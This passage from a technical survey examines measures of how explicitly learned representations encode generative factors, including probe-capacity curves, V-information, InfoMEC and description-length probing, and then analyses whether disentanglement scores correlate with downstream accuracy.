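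The distinction matters for another of Steier's results. For the gap between two electron energy levels (the HOMO-LUMO gap), the residual of the network ANI-2x gave an $R^2$ of 0.331 with ridge regression and 0.784 with an MLP. Composition alone linearly explains 0.389 of the variance of this gap, which leaves 0.611 for everything else. At least 0.17 of the MLP's score must therefore come from composition, which the subtraction was meant to remove. A linear probe on the full code had already reached 0.771. Steier concludes that ANI-2x encodes rich geometric information in a nonlinear form, but the MLP may have done little more than recover the information about composition that Steier had removed.

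Holding the confound constant is safer than subtracting it. Steier also did this, using 38,784 pairs of molecules with the same formula but different structures, so that composition couldn't help any probe, however flexible. A linear classifier predicted which molecule in each pair had the larger gap. It was right for 87.6% of pairs with ANI-2x and 94.6% with PaiNN, the best network, while accuracy with the compositional part of the code stayed near chance.

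### Which probes an invariance argument allows

Hewitt and Liang judged probes by experiment. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive the acceptable probes from the principle that a probe family shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices of coordinates.

They start from two networks that give identical output scores for every input. Each network computes its scores from its last hidden layer by a matrix, so $W'c' = Wc$. If both matrices have full column rank and the codes span their whole space, one can solve for the second code:

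$$c' = (W'^\top W')^{-1} W'^\top W c$$

The two codes differ only by an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the output layer has constants. The networks' behaviour gives no reason to prefer either code. Lee and Kondor therefore require that if a family contains a probe $f(c)$, it also contains $f(Ac + b)$ for every invertible $A$ and every $b$. Otherwise a factor could look accessible in one network and inaccessible in the other.

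This rules out some natural choices. A probe that uses the squares of the dimensions but not their products fails, because rotating the code by 45 degrees turns $c_1^2$ into $\tfrac{1}{2}(c_1 + c_2)^2$, which contains the product $c_1c_2$. Trees of limited depth fail for a similar reason. A fixed set of random Fourier features also fails, because stretching the code changes the frequencies.

To keep the probe shallow, Lee and Kondor add a second requirement that the family be a finite-dimensional linear space, so sums and multiples of its probes also belong to it. They prove that the only families of continuous, real-valued probes that meet both requirements are those made up of all polynomials up to some degree. Apart from constants, linear probes are the simplest such family, and quadratic probes are the next simplest.

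In Lee and Kondor's experiments, as the theory predicts, a linear probe was right 50% of the time on an exclusive-or hidden in 64 dimensions, and a quadratic probe was right 100% of the time. But a full polynomial of degree $\ell$ on $n$ dimensions has $\binom{n+\ell}{\ell}$ coefficients. At degree 2, this is 66 for a ten-dimensional VAE code and about 8.4 million for a hidden layer of size 4,096. They therefore prefer a restricted quadratic probe, which adds a single product of two weighted sums to a linear model.

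They tested the restricted probe on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using scores from linear probes on the language model Pythia-410M. It had an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.872 for the full quadratic probe and 0.755 for a linear model. The subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so Pythia had never processed them together and can't have computed whether they agreed. Pythia supplied the number of each word, and the probe compared them. A quadratic probe therefore computes part of the answer itself even though it belongs to an approved family, which makes invariance a separate matter from Hewitt and Liang's worry.

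The case against MLPs is also weaker than the theorem may make it seem. An MLP of fixed width passes the coordinate test, because its first layer can absorb any linear map and shift. It fails only the second requirement, because the sum of two MLPs generally needs twice as many hidden units. The restricted quadratic probe fails in the same way, because the sum of two products isn't usually a single product. If this failure is acceptable in the probe Lee and Kondor recommend, it probably shouldn't disqualify a small MLP.

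Lee and Kondor limit their symmetry to the last layer and expect that other layers may have different ones. A VAE's code is a clear example, because it feeds into a nonlinear decoder. Almost any smooth invertible map could be applied to the code without changing the reconstructed images, as long as the decoder undid it. The VAE's penalty on the code's distribution excludes many of these maps. The only finite-dimensional probe family that is stable under all of them, including the excluded ones, consists of constants. Mutual information with the generative factors is also stable under all of them, but no encoder can produce a code that has more of it than the raw pixels.

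## Scoring how hard the information is to extract

A code can't carry more information about the generative factors than the pixels do, so total information can't show what an encoder has contributed. A single probe's score depends both on how much of that information the code contains and on how easily the probe can extract it, so the score can't separate the two. Several groups have therefore tried to measure how hard the information is to extract, some by the size of the probe and others by the number of labelled examples it needs.

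### Loss-capacity curves and the score E

Eastwood and colleagues train a series of probes of increasing capacity on the same frozen code. For a factor $z_j$, the procedure is:

1. Choose a class of probes, such as MLPs, and a list of capacities $\kappa_1 < \dots < \kappa_T$.
2. At each capacity, train a probe and record its loss $\ell^t$ on test data. Plotting loss against capacity gives the loss-capacity curve.
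3. Find the lowest loss on the curve, $\ell^{\min}$, and the step $t^*$ at which the code reaches it.
4. Compute the area between the curve and a horizontal line at $\ell^{\min}$, up to step $t^*$:

$$A_j = \sum_{t=2}^{t^*} \left(\frac{\ell^{t-1} + \ell^{t}}{2} - \ell^{\min}\right)(\kappa_t - \kappa_{t-1})$$

5. Divide by the area of a reference triangle and subtract the result from 1:

$$E_j = 1 - \frac{A_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell^b - \ell^*)}$$

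Here $\ell^b$ is the loss of a baseline that ignores the code, such as always predicting the average, and $\ell^*$ is the best possible loss, usually 0. The explicitness E is the mean over factors. It is 1 if the smallest probe does as well as any larger one, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value. If the loss stays at the baseline until the largest probes and then drops, E is negative and can approach −1.

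Take two codes for one factor, with a baseline loss of 1, a best possible loss of 0, and a linear probe at capacity 0:

| Capacity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of code A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss of code B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Code B is more informative under the linear probe (0.70 against 0.60), but code A is more informative under the largest probe (0.95 against 0.70). Code A reaches its lowest loss at capacity 3, so its area is $0.25 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.375$. The triangle's area is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4 \cdot 1 = 2$, so $E = 1 - 0.375/2 \approx 0.81$ for code A. Code B reaches its lowest loss immediately, so its area is 0 and $E = 1$.

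B behaves like a noisy copy of the factor, and A like a nearly exact copy in a curved form. B's higher E does not make it the better code, because E measures each code against its own best result, and A has the lower loss at every capacity above 0. Under the formula, even a code with no information about the factor gets a perfect E, because no probe improves on the baseline and the loss curve is flat.

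E can also fall when a code improves. If A's loss at capacity 4 were 0 instead of 0.05, the area would extend down to 0 and grow to 0.55. E would drop to 0.725, although the new code is at least as good as the old at every capacity. Reporting E without informativeness (I) would therefore mislead readers, and Eastwood and colleagues report the two together.

### How E behaves on trained encoders

These are the values of E on MPI3D for the same three classes of probe that Eastwood and colleagues used to measure informativeness:

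| Code | MLP | Fourier features | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors plus noise | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| True factors, linearly mixed | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| VAE | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet features | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Raw pixels | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

All three classes of probe recover the mixed factors perfectly when given enough capacity. The series of MLPs starts with a linear probe, which is already enough to undo the mixture, while a forest needs deep trees. How explicit a code is therefore depends on the class of probe, and the most useful class is the one that resembles whatever will use the code later.

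The pixels score higher on E than both VAEs under MLPs and forests. E therefore doesn't answer the objection that, with a flexible probe, pixels score at least as high as any encoder's code. Part of the reason is that, when measuring an MLP's capacity, Eastwood and colleagues count only the parameters beyond those of a linear probe, which leaves out the advantage a linear probe gets from a larger code.

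To make this advantage visible, they also report the size of a code, $S = K/L$, the number of factors divided by the number of code dimensions. For autoencoders trained on the seven factors of MPI3D, the scores with MLP probes were:

| Code dimensions | S | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

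Up to ten dimensions, larger codes hold much more information but are no more explicit. Beyond ten dimensions, the amount of information hardly changes, but explicitness (E) rises sharply. A sensible comparison would use codes of equal size or, failing that, count all of the probe's parameters.

The score E also depends on the scale of the capacity axis. Suppose the five capacities in the example of codes A and B stand for probes with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 parameters. On a logarithmic scale the steps are equal, and A's score is 0.81, as before. On a linear scale, nine tenths of the axis lies between the last two probes, where A's curve is flat, and its score rises to 0.99. Eastwood and colleagues computed E on both scales and found that the ranking of their codes stayed essentially the same, except for raw pixels under MLP probes. This exception matters because the comparison with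 raw pixels would show whether encoding the image made the factors easier to read. The gaps between small and large codes also shrank when there were more training images.

E correlated strongly with the downstream performance of small probes in the same study, but a code that is easy to read isn't necessarily easy to control. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sentences that varied in four known concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain). The autoencoders' features scored high on D, I and E but low on C, because a probe for a concept typically kept improving until it had about ten features. Changing the single feature most correlated with a concept often shifted several unrelated concepts in the model's output at once.

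Mueller and colleagues didn't find such high scores for the models' original activations. Yet linear probes on those activations were almost perfect, so the lower scores there may say more about the probes behind D and E than about the activations. (They took the importances for D and C from impurity, a measure that belongs to decision trees, and trees handle mixed directions badly.)

### V-information

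Instead of tracing a whole curve, one can fix a family of probes in advance and ask how much information the best member can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define this quantity. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family, and let $f[c](z)$ be the probability that probe $f$ assigns to the value $z$ after seeing the code $c$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected log loss in the family:

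$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid c) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[c](z)\right]$$

Write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid \varnothing)$ for the lowest loss without access to the code. The V-information from code to factor is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(c \to z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(z \mid c)$$

The probe family must include probes that ignore their input, so that V-information is never negative. A linear probe ignores its input when all its weights are zero.

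If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear predictors of a numerical factor with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, V-information equals the linear $R^2$ times the factor's variance. For a categorical factor and softmax probes, V-information is the highest lower bound on mutual information that any linear probe can provide. V-information by definition leaves out information that the predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ cannot extract, so the amount by which a linear probe falls short of mutual information is part of the definition rather than an estimation error.

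Because V-information counts only what a restricted family of predictors can use, computation can increase it. Two coin flips give 0 bits of linear V-information about their exclusive-or, but 1 bit once the encoder appends their product. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. The ciphertext and the plain text carry the same mutual information about an enemy's plans, but a practical reader can predict the plans only from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for V-information, and an encoder's output can carry more of it than the pixels do for the same family of predictors. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this doesn't contradict the original inequality, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. The restriction also means that V-information can differ by direction. For example,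 a one-way function's output is easy to predict from its input, but not the reverse.

Another advertised benefit of V-information is a guarantee on estimates from finite samples, which general mutual information lacks. For linear probes with bounded weights, the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of code dimensions, but it is loose. With 10,000 examples, and codes and factors scaled to length at most 1, it limits the error to about 0.35 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) at 95% confidence, while the V-information itself can't exceed 0.5 nats. The error limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.035 nats would take a million examples. Actual errors are probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

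Recent work often uses a conditional version, which measures how much a code adds to another input that the probe already has. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares descriptions of raters by how much each one helps to predict a rating when the probe already has the text being rated. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) measures what text adds to a time-series forecast, as the $R^2$ of a ridge regression on both inputs minus the $R^2$ on the time series alone. The paper stresses that the result depends on how the text is embedded, since a linear model can only use the information that the embedding exposes.

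*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that V-information describes the best predictor in the family, not the one in use. In its example, two systems both have one bit of V-information, but one never errs and the other is wrong half the time. A related measure, epiplexity, does not require a named factor. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines it as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, whatever the later task.

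### The InfoMEC scores

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, build a set of three disentanglement scores on these ideas and call it InfoMEC, for modularity, explicitness and compactness. The explicitness score divides V-information by the uncertainty without the code and averages over the $K$ factors:

$$\text{InfoE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{I_{\mathcal{V}}(c \to z_j)}{H_{\mathcal{V}}(z_j \mid \varnothing)}$$

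The family $\mathcal{V}$ is linear, with logistic regression for discrete factors and linear regression for continuous ones, where the ratio equals $R^2$. InfoE is therefore a linear probe's score, and is closer to Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness than to E.

Hsu and colleagues fit these probes without a penalty and score them on the same samples they were fit to. This did little harm in their experiments, because they had 10,000 samples and codes of at most 18 dimensions, but it would inflate the scores of much larger codes.

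InfoM and InfoC use no probe and are computed from a table of the normalised mutual information between each latent dimension and each factor. InfoM divides the largest entry for each dimension by the sum of that dimension's entries, averages the ratios over dimensions, and rescales the result so that the lowest possible value is 0. InfoC does the same for each factor. For continuous codes, Hsu and colleagues estimate the entries from distances between neighbouring samples, because binned estimates varied greatly with the choice of bins.

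Their experiments compare InfoE with the informativeness of a random forest on the same codes. The two encoders below are an ordinary autoencoder and their own quantised one (QLAE), which restricts each code dimension to ten learned values:

| Data set | InfoE, ordinary | InfoE, QLAE | Forest I, ordinary | Forest I, QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| MPI3D | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
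| Falcor3D | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Isaac3D | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The two scores use different units, so only the order of the encoders is comparable. On MPI3D, the ordinary autoencoder is ahead under the linear probe but slightly behind under the forest. One likely cause is that two of MPI3D's factors take 40 values each. An encoder whose dimensions have only ten values must spread such a factor over several dimensions, and it need not do so linearly. On Shapes3D, the linear probe recovers almost all the information in the ordinary autoencoder's code while the forest misses a good deal, as one would expect if the code mixes the factors linearly. Across all the models, InfoE and the forest's informativeness had a rank correlation of 0.77, which is low enough to allow quite a few such disagreements.

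Joshi and colleagues included InfoMEC in their tests with artificial codes. InfoM was undefined with 50 samples and needed roughly 500 to be reliable, and the InfoMEC scores were clearly above zero for codes unrelated to the factors. Scores based on mutual information also performed poorly on codes that store each factor through an invertible nonlinear function, which suggests that the estimates are faulty.

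*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) still uses these scores, with InfoMEC as its main result and DCI reported alongside. Its model improved most on InfoM, and the paper attributes the InfoE and InfoC scores more to the choice of decoder and the number of available code values.

### Description length

V-information assumes someone has already found the best probe in the family. Finding it takes labelled examples, and a code that needs fewer of them is easier to use. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, combines the number of examples needed with the quality of the final probe.

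Suppose Alice has $n$ codes and their labels, while Bob has only the codes. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With $M$ possible labels and no probe, she needs $n \log_2 M$ bits. A probe that predicts the labels well allows a shorter message, but Bob then needs the probe too. The description length is the total number of bits she sends, and there are two common ways to compute it.

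The *variational code* includes the probe in the message. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's weights, and training produces a distribution $\beta$ instead of exact weights:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(z_i \mid c_i)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe, and the second is the number needed to send the labels. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send.

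The *online code* avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without one. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with blocks of growing size. If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_s$ denotes the probe trained on the first $t_s$ examples, the total is

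$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 M - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_s}(z_i \mid c_i)$$

A code from which the probe learns quickly leads to a short message, because the predictions are good from an early stage.

Voita and Titov returned to Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real parts of speech with random tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without its sentence. Description lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits:

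| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the description length is much longer. The extra length comes from the larger network needed to predict the random tags. Training with the variational code prunes unneeded units, and it left 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of ten settings, but the description length was always shorter for the real tags.

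Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is wrong in those eight settings. That seems too harsh, because layer 0 identifies the word and therefore its random tag, but not always its part of speech. Description length instead measures how hard it is to learn the relation between representations and labels.

Code length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. For labelling grammatical constituents from ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 86.4% for the trained network and 77.6% for one with random weights above layer 0, while the online code was nearly twice as long for the random network (1,081 against 570 thousand bits). The variational and online codes mostly agreed, but they differed on coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing). The variational code was slightly shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one (54.3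 against 56.8 thousand bits), while the online code was longer for the random layer (65 against 55 thousand bits). The two methods also ranked the trained layers differently for named entities and for relations between words.

Later work on explaining language models still uses description-length probes. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both describe the variational and online codes as the two standard methods.

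### Loss-data curves and a target loss

A less obvious weakness of description length is that the ranking of codes can depend on how many examples the researcher has. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) explain this with a loss-data curve in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Let $L(n)$ be the expected loss of a probe trained on $n$ examples. An ordinary test loss is the height of the curve at one $n$. Mutual information corresponds to the height as $n$ goes to infinity, given a flexible enough probe. The online description length is essentially the area under the curve from 0 to $n$.

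A factor that extends exclusive-or to many bits illustrates the problem. It is 1 if an odd number of certain bits in the data are 1. One code consists of the raw bits, say 50 of them. Another is a single bit that equals the factor but is flipped 10% of the time. With the noisy bit, the probe reaches a loss of 0.47 bits almost immediately and never improves. The raw bits are useless until the probe has seen about 50 examples, after which it can solve for the rule exactly (by Gaussian elimination) and the loss drops to 0. The noisy bit has the lower loss up to about 50 examples and the shorter description length up to about 107. After that, the raw bits are better on both measures.

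Whitney and colleagues fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ instead of the number of examples. The surplus description length is the area of the curve above the target, and the sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach it:

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\, L(i) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \varepsilon\text{SC} = \min\{n : L(n) \leq \varepsilon\}$$

With a target of 0.1 bits, the raw bits have a surplus of about 45 bits and the noisy bit has an infinite surplus. With a target of 0.5 bits, the noisy bit meets the target almost immediately and the raw bits have a surplus of 25 bits. The choice of target can therefore still reverse the ranking, but a researcher can justify a target by what the application needs more easily than a data set size.

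The reversals also occur with real codes. Whitney and colleagues compared three codes for recognising handwritten digits: the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs (CIFAR-10), the raw pixels, and the code of a VAE trained on the digits.

| Measure | Photograph network | Pixels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length, 60 examples | 123 | 147 | 94 |
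| Loss, 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length, 31,936 examples | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| SDL, target 0.1 | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| Examples needed, target 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

With 60 examples the VAE looks best, although no probe is good enough to be useful. With the full set it has the highest loss of the three, though its early lead keeps its description length just below that of the pixels. The target-based measures gave only lower bounds at 60 examples, correctly indicating that there was too little data to decide. For part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, description length ranked layer 0 first with 461 examples and last with 474,838. The stability that Voita and Titov found across probe settings therefore doesn't extend to changes in the amount of data.

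All of these numbers still depend on the probe. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, object that reporting several probes gives a latent code several incompatible scores. They instead combine the probes in one online code, weighting them before each label by how well they have predicted so far.

Adding a probe increases the description length very little, even if the probe turns out to be useless. If each of $K$ probes starts with a weight of $1/K$, the joint description length exceeds that of the best single probe by at most $\log_2 K$ bits, or 2 bits for four probes. Li and colleagues also allow the weights to move between probes over time, which gave clearly shorter codes than a fixed mixture. Small probes tend to predict better at the start and large ones later, so no single probe is best throughout. The experimenter still has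 to choose which probes to include.

### What each measure holds fixed

The measures differ most on codes that are noisy copies of a factor and on codes that encode a factor exactly, but in a form that a linear probe can't decode at all.

| Measure | Fixed in advance | Noisy copy | Exact but nonlinear copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoE | Linear probes | Limited by the noise | 0 |
| I with a large probe | One high capacity | Limited by the noise | 1 |
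| E | Probe class, capacity scale, amount of data | About 1 | Low or negative |
| V-information | Probe family | Limited by the noise | From 0 to the maximum, depending on the family |
| Description length | Number of examples, training method | Keeps growing with $n$ | High at first, then nearly flat |
| SDL and sample complexity | Target loss, training method | Small or infinite, depending on the target | Finite if the probe can learn the rule |

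A researcher choosing an encoder for a system with few labels should probably report sample complexity at the loss the system can tolerate. For a claim about how a code is organised, the whole loss-capacity curve is more informative than E because it also shows how much information the code holds and whether the ranking of two codes reverses at some capacity.

Extracting a factor can also require little data but high probe capacity. Voita and Titov's two coding methods largely agreed, so they argue that a small probe and a small training set reflect the same property, the strength of the regularity in the data. The factor hidden in 50 bits is a counterexample. A probe that solves equations finds the rule from about 50 examples, but a polynomial probe does no better than guessing until its degree equals the number of bits in the rule. The same code would therefore get nearly the worst possible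 result on a loss-capacity curve for polynomials.

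## Whether the link between disentanglement scores and downstream accuracy is an artefact

Researchers want disentangled codes partly because they expect such codes to make later tasks easier. Locatello and colleagues found that encoders with higher disentanglement scores often did give more accurate predictions, but they doubted that disentanglement was the cause. They suggested that the correlation might be "an artifact of the linear model" that some scores use to relate code dimensions to factors. Their results largely test this explanation, because most of the scores in their study don't use a linear model.

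### The correlations

The encoders came from six training methods, the β-VAE and five relatives. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the code's dimensions, two versions of DIP-VAE penalise correlation between them, and AnnealedVAE gradually raises how much information the code may carry. Locatello and colleagues trained every method with six penalty settings and 50 random seeds, giving 1,800 encoders per data set and 14,400 in total. The eight data sets were dSprites, Cars3D, Shapes3D, MPI3D, SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and three harder versions of dSprites. Color-dSprites gives the shapes random colours, Noisy-dSprites has a noisy background, and Scream-dSprites uses patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream* as the background.

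The downstream task was to predict the factors themselves. For each factor, the researchers trained a classifier on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 codes. The classifier was either a logistic regression, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, or gradient boosted trees with default settings. Downstream accuracy is the test accuracy averaged over factors. Within each data set, the researchers computed the rank correlation between each disentanglement score and downstream accuracy. This correlation is high if encoders with higher scores also tend to have higher accuracy.

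Modularity did not correlate with downstream accuracy in the way the other scores did. For the others, the pattern depended on the data set:

| Data set | Correlation with downstream accuracy | Correlation of the scores with each other |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, Color-dSprites, Scream-dSprites | Present | Strong |
| Noisy-dSprites | Present | Mild |
| Shapes3D | Present to some degree | Mild |
| Cars3D, SmallNORB, MPI3D | Weaker or absent | Mild |

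*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) had already reported this pattern for more than 12,000 encoders, on datasets that did not include MPI3D. The 2020 paper also added a seventh score, the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how far a code dimension moves when factors other than its own change. The 2020 paper describes the downstream correlations in the same words as the 2019 paper, so it is unclear whether the description covers IRS.

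The weak result on Cars3D may be due to the large number of car types. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, notes that one factor in the dataset has far more classes than the others. That factor is car type, which has 183 classes, and a random sample of 100 images contains only about 77 of them. A classifier trained on that sample can't predict the remaining types, however well the encoder has arranged the code. Car type is also one of only three factors in the average.

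### The artefact argument in four premises

Locatello and colleagues state the worry in one sentence and don't spell out the reasoning. A version that would support the conclusion needs roughly these premises:

1. The scores that correlate with downstream accuracy use a linear model to relate code dimensions to factors.
2. A linear model gives a code a higher score when the factors are easier to read linearly, whether or not the code keeps them apart.
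3. Downstream accuracy also rises when the factors are easier to read linearly.
4. Nothing else links the scores to downstream accuracy.

If all four were true, the correlation would be no evidence that disentanglement helps, and it should disappear once researchers replaced the linear model.

The BetaVAE score and SAP both use a linear estimator, which for SAP is a linear support vector machine. The study computed three other scores without one, using binned mutual information for MIG, a majority vote for the FactorVAE score and boosted trees for D. These three also correlate with downstream accuracy, so the correlation doesn't require a linear estimator.

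Locatello and colleagues' wording of the worry doesn't match their own implementation. They cite Eastwood and Williams's framework and Kumar and colleagues' SAP for the "linear model". SAP does use a linear model, but Eastwood and Williams offered both the lasso and a random forest, and the 2020 study used neither. A page earlier, Locatello and colleagues describe the two approaches as relying on a random forest and an SVM. They refer readers to their section on downstream tasks for a discussion of the artefact, but that section raises a different doubt, that the scores may partly capture informativeness. They define informativeness as how accessible the factors are to linear models, so they may have meant the same worry in both places. Locatello repeats both passages in the thesis without reconciling them.

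A comparison of MIG with Modularity also counts against premise 1. Both scores start from the same table of mutual informations, computed with the same 20 bins, yet only MIG correlates with downstream accuracy. This difference must come from how the two scores summarise the table, not from the estimator.

Premise 2 holds for some codes but not for others. If an encoder mixes size and position by a 45-degree rotation, a linear probe still recovers both factors exactly, but D computed with the lasso is 0. SAP is also 0, because the two dimensions predict size equally well. Linear estimators thus give the lowest possible score to a code with perfect linear accuracy, and such codes would weaken a positive correlation between score and accuracy.

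The premise is more plausible for codes that store nonlinear functions of the factors. SAP's linear SVM and a penalised logistic regression would both perform poorly on the code that stores the 15th power of each factor, so SAP and downstream accuracy would both be low despite perfect disentanglement. VAEs are unlikely to produce a code this extreme, but milder nonlinearity could contribute to SAP's correlation with downstream accuracy.

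Premise 3 is reasonable for logistic regression, but the study also used boosted trees for the downstream task. Locatello reports that disentanglement scores, especially D, generally correlated better with the accuracy of boosted trees than with that of logistic regression. One would expect the reverse if linear models had created the correlation. Locatello attributes the difference to the trees' "stronger axis bias". Trees need fewer splits when each factor has its own dimension.

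The link between disentanglement scores and downstream accuracy reflects a real benefit of disentanglement for someone who plans to use tree-based models. The benefit may not extend to a downstream model that can combine dimensions freely, such as an MLP.

D and the downstream task still overlap, because both use boosted trees. To compute D, the study trained boosted trees with default settings on 10,000 codes to predict each factor. It did the same for the largest version of the downstream task. The accuracy of the trees used to compute D is the informativeness score I from the same framework, so I and this downstream accuracy are the same quantity, apart from sampling noise. A correlation between D and this downstream accuracy is therefore a correlation between D and I.

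### The rival explanation: missing factors

Premise 4 fails because the scores and the downstream task both concern the generative factors, so an encoder that loses information about a factor tends to do worse on both. Locatello and colleagues offer this explanation in their section on downstream tasks, where they say it isn't clear whether disentangled codes perform better or whether some scores also measure informativeness.

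An idealised example shows how strong the effect can be. Take five factors with ten equally likely values each, and three encoders with ten-dimensional codes. The encoders keep five, four and three of the factors, and each stores every factor it keeps exactly, in a dimension of its own. The unused dimensions vary slightly and at random. No dimension in any of these codes carries information about more than one factor, so one could call all three perfectly disentangled. With unlimited data for the mutual informations, the scores would be:

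| | Five factors kept | Four kept | Three kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream accuracy | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| MIG | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| FactorVAE score | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D with boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| BetaVAE score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Downstream accuracy drops because a classifier can only guess the missing factors, and it guesses right one time in ten. MIG and SAP drop because a missing factor has no gap between its best and second-best dimensions. The FactorVAE score ignores dimensions that hardly vary, so when the fixed factor is a missing one, its vote goes to a dimension that encodes another factor, and the prediction is wrong. The BetaVAE classifier can identify one missing factor by elimination, but it can't tell two apart.

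D drops because of the way trees report importance, even though it is supposed to depend only on whether dimensions mix factors. The importances for each factor are shares that add up to 1, even if the trees can't predict the factor at all. Trees trained on a missing factor fit noise. If they spread their splits evenly over the ten dimensions, each dimension gets an importance of 0.1 for a factor it carries no information about. A dimension that perfectly encodes the heart's size would then appear to encode a little of the missing factor too, and its score would fall from 1 to 0.81.

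So MIG, the FactorVAE score and D can all correlate with downstream accuracy without any linear model and without any difference in how well the codes separate the factors they contain. Modularity has no term that directly penalises a missing factor, which may be why it behaves differently. (It also gives unused dimensions the same weight as used ones, which probably adds noise.)

The encoders in the study do seem to have differed in how many factors they kept. On Scream-dSprites, the decoders' reconstructions lost the object's shape. AnnealedVAE performed poorly on this data set, and some of its encoders had low downstream accuracy. The choice of training method alone explained 90% of the variance in the BetaVAE score there, compared with 31% on ordinary dSprites and 1% on Cars3D. The correlation on Scream-dSprites may therefore mostly reflect the difference between AnnealedVAE, which failed,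 and the five methods that did better. If so, it is weak evidence about differences among encoders that work.

The agreement between the scores also fits this explanation. The scores correlate strongly with each other only on data sets where they also correlate with downstream accuracy. One would expect this if the number of factors in the code varied a lot between encoders on those data sets and moved all the scores together. Noisy-dSprites fits less well, since the scores agree only mildly there.

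None of this proves that informativeness accounts for the whole correlation. Informativeness doesn't explain why trees gave higher correlations than logistic regression, which seems to be a real effect of the code's layout. Separating the two explanations would require comparing encoders that are equally informative but differ in disentanglement, which Locatello and colleagues didn't do.

### No reliable gain in sample efficiency

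Proponents of disentanglement usually argue that giving each factor its own dimension should let a downstream model learn from fewer examples, as well as raise its accuracy. To test whether fewer examples are enough, Locatello and colleagues divided each encoder's downstream accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000, and called the ratio statistical efficiency. If disentanglement speeds up learning, encoders with higher disentanglement scores should have a higher ratio.

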